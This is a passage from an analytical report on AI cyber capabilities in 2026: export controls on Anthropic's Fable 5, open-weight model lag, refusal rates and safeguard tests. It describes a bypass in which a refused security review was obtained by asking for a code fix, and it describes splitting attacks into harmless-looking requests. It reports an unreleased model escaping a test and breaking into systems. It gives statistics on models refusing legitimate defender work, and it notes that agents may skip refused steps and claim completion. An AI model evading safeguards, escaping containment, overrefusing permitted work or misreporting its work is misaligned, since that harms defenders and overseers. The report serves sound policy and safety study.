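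Anthropic showed Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws, Amazon's research paper, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Programmers need such scripts, but a script may have to attempt the attack that the fix should stop. Moussouris concluded that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at defense.

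Anthropic then tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it was the right comparison to make. If the result holds, an attacker who lost access to this bypass lost almost nothing. The result doesn't settle whether someone might later have found a more dangerous bypass.

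On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed blocked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after the review that Miller (2026) described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

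Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. One of the scale's four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools already allow. According to Anthropic, Amazon's finding would score low on this criterion.

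Security specialists objected to the order at once, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter organized by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), experts warned that AI companies, fearing similar orders, might now remove abilities that defenders rely on. As an example of what was at stake, Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws that it later fixed in Firefox. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised two US presidents, added that American banks are connected to foreign ones, so weaker defenses abroad could also hurt the United States.

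Mozilla got its results while Mythos Preview was open only to selected users, so they don't show that the public needs such a model, but they do suggest why withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted partners was harmful. The problem reported before the withdrawal was a way around the safeguards on Fable 5.

Neither Anthropic nor the officials quoted in these accounts reported any measured effect on attackers. Moussouris later wrote that attackers continued with GPT-5.5 and other models, but gave no data. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few attackers could have come to depend on it. The harm to defenders is also poorly measured, because nobody counted the flaws that went unfixed during those weeks.

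### How refusals get in defenders' way

Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI measured how often three models from 2024 refused legitimate requests from defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). They used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

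| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analyzing logs | 0% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Saying that the user had authorization | 21.8% |
| Not saying so | 11.6% |

Saying that they were allowed to do the work did not help students. When the researchers removed those statements from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statements themselves raised refusals, though the requests that included them may also have been more sensitive. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to distrust such claims.

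The study counts vague answers as refusals, and a program sorted the answers by looking for typical phrases, so some of the 12.2% may have been unhelpful answers rather than refusals. The models are also long out of date, and the rates are weak evidence about Fable 5, which passes flagged requests to an older model.

The study also didn't test malicious requests, so it can't show whether the refusals did more good than harm. In the earlier invented example, a filter that caught 90% of malicious requests and 3% of good ones did three times as much good as harm. If it caught 12.2% of good requests instead, that ratio would fall to about 0.7, meaning more harm than good. But the example assumed one malicious request for every 10,000 good ones. Malicious requests are probably more common among security questions, and with one for every 1,000 good ones, the ratio would be about 7.

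The evidence on newer models is mostly anecdotal and often comes from companies with something to sell. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, published by the online document storage company Box, relays a researcher's report that Fable 5 handed ordinary forensic and incident-response work to the older Opus 4.8. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the makers of the open agent framework OpenWorker report that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete a security review of their own software. They finished the review with two open-weight models and concluded that open models make software safer.

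Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of a company that sells security products, describes a more serious case. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so its staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The switch delayed the response. Talos recommends that security teams keep their own model that rarely or never refuses. It gives no refusal rates, but it advises organizations to measure how often their models refuse.

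A provider can correct some of this. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to let through more harmless questions, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains. In June, however, the cyber classifier began letting through fewer harmless requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes basing refusals on what a request would technically involve instead of on its topic or the user's stated purpose. Rules based on topic or purpose block many defenders and still miss attackers who disguise what they want. But even careful analysis of a request's content can't always show who owns the code.

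Verification programs like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber address that problem. A claim typed into a chat is weak evidence because anyone can type it, but an attacker has to work harder to fake an identity check and a record of past security work. For approved users, verification should remove many of the refusals that Campbell and colleagues found.

Access by approval does less for people who never apply or don't qualify. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris predicts that most organizations will never get access to Mythos, including those that most need help. A company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night can't wait two days for approval. When a model refuses a request during automated defense, the agent may skip the step and report that it has finished, whereas a person could reword the question. Users of Mythos 5 also learned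 in June that approval lasts only as long as the provider and the government allow.

### Ordinary weaknesses

The case for strengthening targets holds regardless of who gains more from AI. Saxe lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks: administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second proof of identity, old software with known flaws, accounts with too many permissions, networks without internal barriers, and broken logging. Fixing these helps whichever model the attacker uses, and it doesn't require predicting how long a capability will stay scarce.

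These fixes also help at different stages of an attack. If someone steals a password, a second proof of identity may keep them out. If they get in anyway, tight permissions and internal barriers limit where they can go, and working logs give defenders a chance to notice them. A better model may help an attacker get past one of these obstacles faster, but the attacker still has to deal with the rest.

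Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should focus on such measures instead of policing models. His company sells products of this kind. Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC gave similar advice to Axios, but said that many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up with AI-powered threats.

The main objection to relying on hardening is that small companies may have nobody to do the work. Axios reports, citing Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, that at least one in five incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. In about a quarter of those, the attacker exploited a software flaw, and faster patching might have stopped some of these attacks. The other incidents call for different work, such as protecting accounts and training staff.

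Old systems are even harder to secure. Zhuo and colleagues point to embedded devices and niche web services that hardly anyone maintains. Some may never get a patch, and an attacker who gets into one can use it to reach more important machines. If AI makes these systems profitable to attack, their owners will need to protect them before they can replace them.

Suppliers and cloud companies can do part of the security work for their customers. A supplier can fix a flaw once for all of them or ship products with safer settings, and a cloud company can patch its own servers without waiting for each client. Restricting a model can give them months to do this, but old equipment stays in use for years. If a hospital can't replace a vulnerable scanner until 2031, a delay of a few months helps only if someone uses that time to move the scanner onto a separate network.

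## How long restricted capabilities stay out of attackers' reach

The lead time is how long restriction delays attackers. It runs from the day a capability appears in a restricted model to the day it appears in a model anyone can use. After that, attackers have an equal substitute and the restriction prevents nothing. The lead time usually ends when an open-weight model gains the capability, because nobody can cut off access to such a model.

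Researchers use test scores to estimate closed models' lead over open-weight models. Some find the first closed model that scored as well as a new open-weight model and count the days between the two releases. Others count the days from that closed model's release to the present, so the estimate grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses both methods for general ability. On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lead by the second method had grown to 93 days.

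An attacker waiting for a particular ability cares about the first number. Raschka points out that neither number includes the time a closed model spent inside its company before release. General ability is also only a rough guide to hacking ability, which several groups have measured separately.

### The lag in hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. It puts their lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

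The lower end of that range comes from 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a skill such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

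The upper end comes from cyber ranges. In one, The Last Ones, a model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the strongest models even then.

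AISI trusts the range results less because it has only a few ranges. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to do the next step or because it lost track of a long task. If the model lost track, a better agent framework might get it further. AISI made no special effort to tune the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who spends weeks adapting one model might close part of the gap.

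The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. These are AISI's figures at the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One range attempt of 100 million tokens | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time (Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro). For the price of one range attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all. But an attacker who tries thousands of poorly defended targets may do better with a cheap model several months behind than with the best one.

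Other groups got similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months. In general ability, CAISI found the model closer to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Another study found that an earlier model, GLM-5, was 5.7 months behind, according to an article on the website 4o4-ai that summarizes a newsletter by Jack Clark.

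*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models in October 2026 using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists closed models with similar scores: GPT-5.4 from March at 157, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, at 162 and 165. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Lee and Barry counted back from October to get their lag of 6-7 months, so it doesn't contradict AISI's shorter lag. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

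### Kimi K3 in July

By June 2026, some commentators thought the lead time was already over. Uren (2026) argued in a security newsletter that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about Mythos moot, because nobody could limit such abilities to well-meaning users any longer. A month later, AISI and CAISI tested the strongest open-weight candidate so far and found it still far behind at one important skill.

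The candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which appeared on July 16 with its weights due by the end of the month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. In ExploitBench, a model tries to write an exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets partial credit for milestones such as making the program crash. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

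*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. Kimi K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score came from partial progress. The American models achieved it on an average of 20. The real difference is larger than the difference in scores, because an attacker can do little with an exploit that only crashes the browser.

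The gap was smaller on The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models.

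### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model with Anthropic's restricted one from June. AISI used three new ranges with better defenses than the old ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of that network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model got through the hardest range. Each success with Kimi cost about $42, and Kimi didn't refuse any tasks.

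Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on the first network is about 7% to 65% for Kimi and about 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. But the results rule out a gap like the one on ExploitBench in July, where one model almost never succeeds at something the other does half the time.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that testers again switched off the closed model's safeguards but used Kimi as released. Kimi may therefore be the better tool for an attacker, since only approved users can access Mythos 5, and its public version, Fable 5, routes many hacking requests to an older model.

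Moonshot was far behind in July but level with a June model by December, partly because Kimi improved a lot. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot kept the same base model and put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes and failures. On Moonshot's own test of exploit writing, Kimi K3 scored 33%, and an early version of K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% about three months later. When scores rise that fast, a 44-point gap can amount to a lag of only a few months.

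AISI also used an older model for its later comparison. In July, AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the best American models of the day, but in December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with a model that was six months old, and the best American models had improved since then. Martin notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the hardest range, which both Kimi and Mythos 5 had failed to complete.

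Finally, the tests measured different skills. A model can break into a network through weak passwords and known flaws without writing a new browser exploit, and even Kimi K3 had managed a full network attack once. So the range results alone don't show that K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 at writing exploits, though Moonshot's own scores suggest it got much closer.

Moonshot published Kimi's weights for download on November 4, just under five months after Mythos 5's release on June 9. The lead time was about seven months if Mythos Preview could already have done as well on these ranges in April. In June, Anthropic had expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot had one a little sooner than that, at least for network attacks.

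| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, older ranges | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, index of security tests | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months, counted back from October |
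| AISI, newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | about 2 months |

### Removing hacking material before release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to undo. A developer that wants to publish weights and still limit misuse therefore has to make the model less capable of attacks before releasing it.

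Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro in response to growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that the model's score on the company's hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

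That is still far above Kimi K3's 33%. The removal erased about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. If the score had risen evenly over the roughly three months between the two models, that would be a little over two weeks of progress. The last points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, so the removal may have set attackers back by more than that. But the trimmed model did as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused nothing.

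It isn't surprising that so much ability remained, because writing an exploit mostly takes a detailed understanding of how a program works, and a model gains much of that by learning to find and fix bugs. Zhuo and colleagues made the same point about models trained without malicious code. Removing more of this knowledge would make the model worse at ordinary programming, which is what most customers want it for. Any ability removed to stop attackers is also unavailable to defenders who use Kimi to test their own systems.

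Removing a skill from a model still has one advantage over training the model to refuse, because an attacker can't recover the skill by stripping out refusals. They would have to teach it to the model, which takes expertise, data and computing power. A state group could probably do that. Most novices couldn't, but they could download a version that someone else had retrained.

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It published the model's scores on two hacking tests before releasing the weights. The delay was a very short version of Project Glasswing. Two weeks is enough to warn software makers and fix a few urgent flaws, but the owners of most systems need longer to install the fixes.

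### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

*Chip controls.* The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, where the strongest open-weight models come from. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Much of K3.1 Pro's improvement came from extra computing power, so tighter controls could plausibly slow the next jump of this kind. Yet Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of American developers with a seventh of the computing power. Some of that computing power came from smuggled chips, as in the case Gomes describes.

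Chip controls also don't restrict open-weight models from American companies. Amazon's Ergo, the best of these, was 175 days behind in general ability when it came out, by Raschka's count, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind. Amazon has plenty of chips, so the lag must also depend on other things, such as how much a company invests in a model it plans to give away.

Running a model also takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than fits in a home computer's memory. An attacker can rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, but then the provider might notice the misuse. Attackers who want to work entirely on their own machines have to wait longer, until a smaller model is capable enough. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that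 models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models' general ability within a year.

Kimi K3 was much better at other things than at writing exploits, and distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may help explain why. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that a model trained on the answers of American models would not learn the skills those models refuse to show. If so, safeguards on closed models also keep dangerous skills out of models trained on their answers.

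The effect may not last, though. K3.1 Pro became good at exploits within about three months, and Maier attributes its gains mainly to reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from whether its exploit works instead of from another model's answers. Kimi K3 might also have been weak for a simpler reason, such as Moonshot not training it much for security work. Blocking copying would probably still slow developers' progress in general ability, which hacking ability partly depends on.

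*Stolen weights.* If someone stole a restricted model's files, the lead time over the thief would end at once. A criminal might sell the files or post them online, and then everyone would have the model. A spy agency would have good reason to keep them secret, so comparisons of public models would still show a lag of several months even though one of the most dangerous attackers had none. The measured lag is therefore only an upper limit on how long a restriction works against capable states, which may also have strong models of their own.

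Developers also influence the lag by deciding what to release. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to an average of four months since January 2026. Their methods differ too much for a firm conclusion, but nothing suggests that the lag is fixed. AISI warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By November, K3.1 Pro had repeated them on the ranges.

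### Is a few months enough to patch?

A few months of early access can be enough for a large software maker to fix many security bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both stronger models and Mozilla's better methods of steering them and filtering out false alarms, so some of the gain might have come without the restricted model.

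A fix protects customers only after they install it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lead time is 150 days and that a software maker needs 60 days to find its flaws and 40 to write and test the fixes. Its customers then have 50 days to install them. A browser that updates itself needs only a few days, but a hospital that tests every update before it touches a medical device may need more than 50. If the software maker has no early access and starts only when the open-weight model comes out, its customers have no head start.

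The end of the lead time also endangers people who don't yet have a published fix for their software. Until recently, it took a skilled person to turn such a fix into an exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off, but fewer.

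By October, an open-weight model could do similar work. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to attack six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The flaws it exploited had already been fixed in Firefox's public code, but the fixes hadn't reached users. Without human help, the model built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed on Chrome, though Bogaart and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger model might change that.

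Firefox users couldn't have protected themselves by updating sooner, because there was no update to install. Only Mozilla could close the gap between publishing a fix's code and releasing the update, either by releasing updates faster or by publishing the code later. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the code alone.

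The opposite view is that losing the lead time isn't such a disaster. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the fall of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April, because GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and little had changed in the month after its release. After a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October, Lambert partly reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert now thinks "fine" was too mild a word for a costly period of upheaval, but still expects faster growth in attacks rather than a sudden collapse. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get a user to visit the malicious page.

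However, GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because software makers, some of them using Mythos Preview, had spent months fixing flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. It also scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so it may not have been an equal substitute.

Britain's NCSC, which AISI cites, expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, that will happen between April and July. To be ready by then, organizations have to find and fix their weaknesses with whatever models they can already use.

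## Whether refusals and filters stop attackers in tests

Since Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model, only Fable 5's safeguards prevent an ordinary customer from getting Mythos-level help with an attack. So even before an open-weight model catches up, restricting a capability works only as well as the refusals and classifiers on the public version. Researchers have tested such safeguards using volunteers, agents that attack practice servers, and testers who try to defeat the safeguards. The protection they found ranges from almost none to very strong, depending largely on the model and the kind of request.

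### RAND's randomized trial

The best evidence about human attackers comes from a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried practice attacks on networks, operating systems and flawed software. Half, chosen at random, could use leading chatbots of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half worked without AI. RAND wanted to know what AI does for less skilled attackers, so it recruited novices and technical people, some with a little security background, but no expert hackers.

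On the easiest of three complete attacks, novices with AI succeeded 18 percentage points more often than novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference. If the two skill levels were equally large and everyone tried the easiest attack, each of the four groups had about 39 people. An 18-point difference would then have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The result is compatible with AI giving no help and with AI getting more than a third of novices through an attack they would otherwise have failed.

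Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot taught people some basics and perhaps encouraged them to keep going. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, and the people who finished with AI may differ from those who finished without it.

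Half of the participants with AI (roughly 39 people) had a request refused at least once, and 40% of those (roughly 16) had to ask again at least three times. According to Aguirre and colleagues, this made participants less efficient.

Refusals might therefore explain why AI helped so little, but the models might also have been too weak. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because RAND randomly assigned access to AI but not exposure to refusals. People who get further into an attack ask riskier questions, so the participants who met refusals may have been the more successful ones. A third group using the same models without safeguards would have shown whether refusals were the cause.

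Still, refusals probably weren't the main obstacle. Half of the participants with AI never got a refusal, yet nearly everybody failed the harder attacks. Most of the others needed fewer than three follow-ups to get past a refusal, which takes a few minutes of the eight hours they had. Refusals might matter more in a real attack, where they could scare off a novice who worries about being reported.

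### An agent repeats the trial

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no real security knowledge. A person supervised the agent, mainly to deal with stuck processes.

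This suggests that the chatbots in the trial were too weak, or too awkward for novices to use, but it doesn't show which. Sonnet and Opus 4.6 were newer models, and the agent could run commands itself instead of explaining them to a person who might get them wrong. No challenge went unsolved because of any safeguards the models had.

That doesn't necessarily mean the safeguards failed. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into practice machines to find a hidden piece of text. Students often do these challenges, and a provider has good reason to let them. Nobody was defending the machines. In at least one case, a model also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

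Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Stricter refusals might have delayed this, but not for long, because the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks four months later.

### Four hundred attacks without a lasting refusal

In March 2026, Erdem, an independent researcher, had four models attack the same practice server 100 times each (*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, 2026). The server ran three deliberately weak services: a website with a database flaw, a login with an easy password, and a file server that let anyone in. The prompt described the work as an authorized penetration test. No model persistently refused, and the first successful exploit typically came within 15 to 30 seconds.

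| Model | Broke into all three services | Broke into one or two | Broke into none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 8 | 31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (open-weight) | 25 | 54 | 21 |

An earlier draft of the study reported a refusal rate of 42% for Claude. Erdem checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers, so automated counts of refusals can be badly wrong. The overload cut 39 of Claude's runs short, and in the other 61 Claude broke into everything.

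If a model doesn't refuse in 100 runs, its true refusal rate under the same conditions is probably below 3%. For Claude, which had 61 uninterrupted runs, the limit is about 5%. But Erdem used only one prompt and an easy target, and the models were small or about a year old. If a model refused in the first two steps, the software automatically asked again and repeated that the work was authorized, so the study counts those refusals only if the model refused again.

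A bigger problem with treating this as evidence that safeguards fail is that Erdem owned the server and had authorized the attack, so refusing would have been a mistake. Erdem didn't run a comparison in which the agent lacked permission, so the study can't show how the same models would respond to a criminal.

It does show how much a model may have to take on trust, since a criminal could have written the same prompt. Providers also can't count on models to distrust claims of permission. Students who said they had permission got more refusals in the competition data that Campbell and colleagues studied, but here prompts with the same kind of claim got none.

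### Harmless parts of a harmful job

In describing Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that a penetration tester's work differs from a criminal's only in who does it and whether they are authorized. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block such work for everyone until Anthropic can reliably limit help with it to people it trusts.

For finding flaws, Anthropic draws the line differently. It tries to block Fable 5 only from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. The filter therefore allows for attackers using another model instead, and the line has to move whenever an open-weight model improves. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works the same way. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before the flaw was known, would have been serious. The same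 jailbreak would now get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested ten models on eight simple attacks of the kind a low-skilled attacker, or "script kiddie", might try. They split each attack into harmless-looking steps and requested them one at a time. The models rarely refused, though they recognized the safety concerns when the researchers asked about them separately. Most of the models wrote functionally complete code.

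The researchers also compared novices who had code from the models with novices who had only the internet. In 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They did better on seven of the eight tasks. In a second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, a random person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of beating a random person without it, but with only eight tasks this could be luck. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, the weaker ones closed almost half the gap to the best when they had it.

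This fits RAND's trial, in which AI helped novices most at the beginning. Getting one step further matters little if the attack still fails, but more if the attacker can then have an AI agent do the rest.

To notice an attack that has been divided into small requests, a provider has to look at many requests together. Judging each one more carefully isn't enough by itself. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes rating a request partly by how much of an attack the answer would carry out. That is sensible when someone asks for a finished tool, but each small part of a divided attack gets a low rating because it carries out so little of the attack.

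*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well attackers can get around refusals by dividing a question into smaller ones. The researchers wrote new questions because existing ones didn't test refusals. Two Claude models, for example, answered more than 99.9% of a leading set of misuse questions without refusing. The researchers wanted questions that weak models couldn't answer and well-guarded models would refuse. From 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them, and about 51% when the researchers divided the questions. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the questions were multiple-choice.

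Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the divided questions. They report AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The last column of the table, which isn't from the study, estimates how many harmful cases a detector would catch if it were allowed to flag 1% of the harmless ones. This estimate assumes that the suspicion scores for harmful and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width.

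| Detector | What it reads | AUC | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One request | 0.60 | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | One request | 0.76 | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger model | A user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 | 21% |

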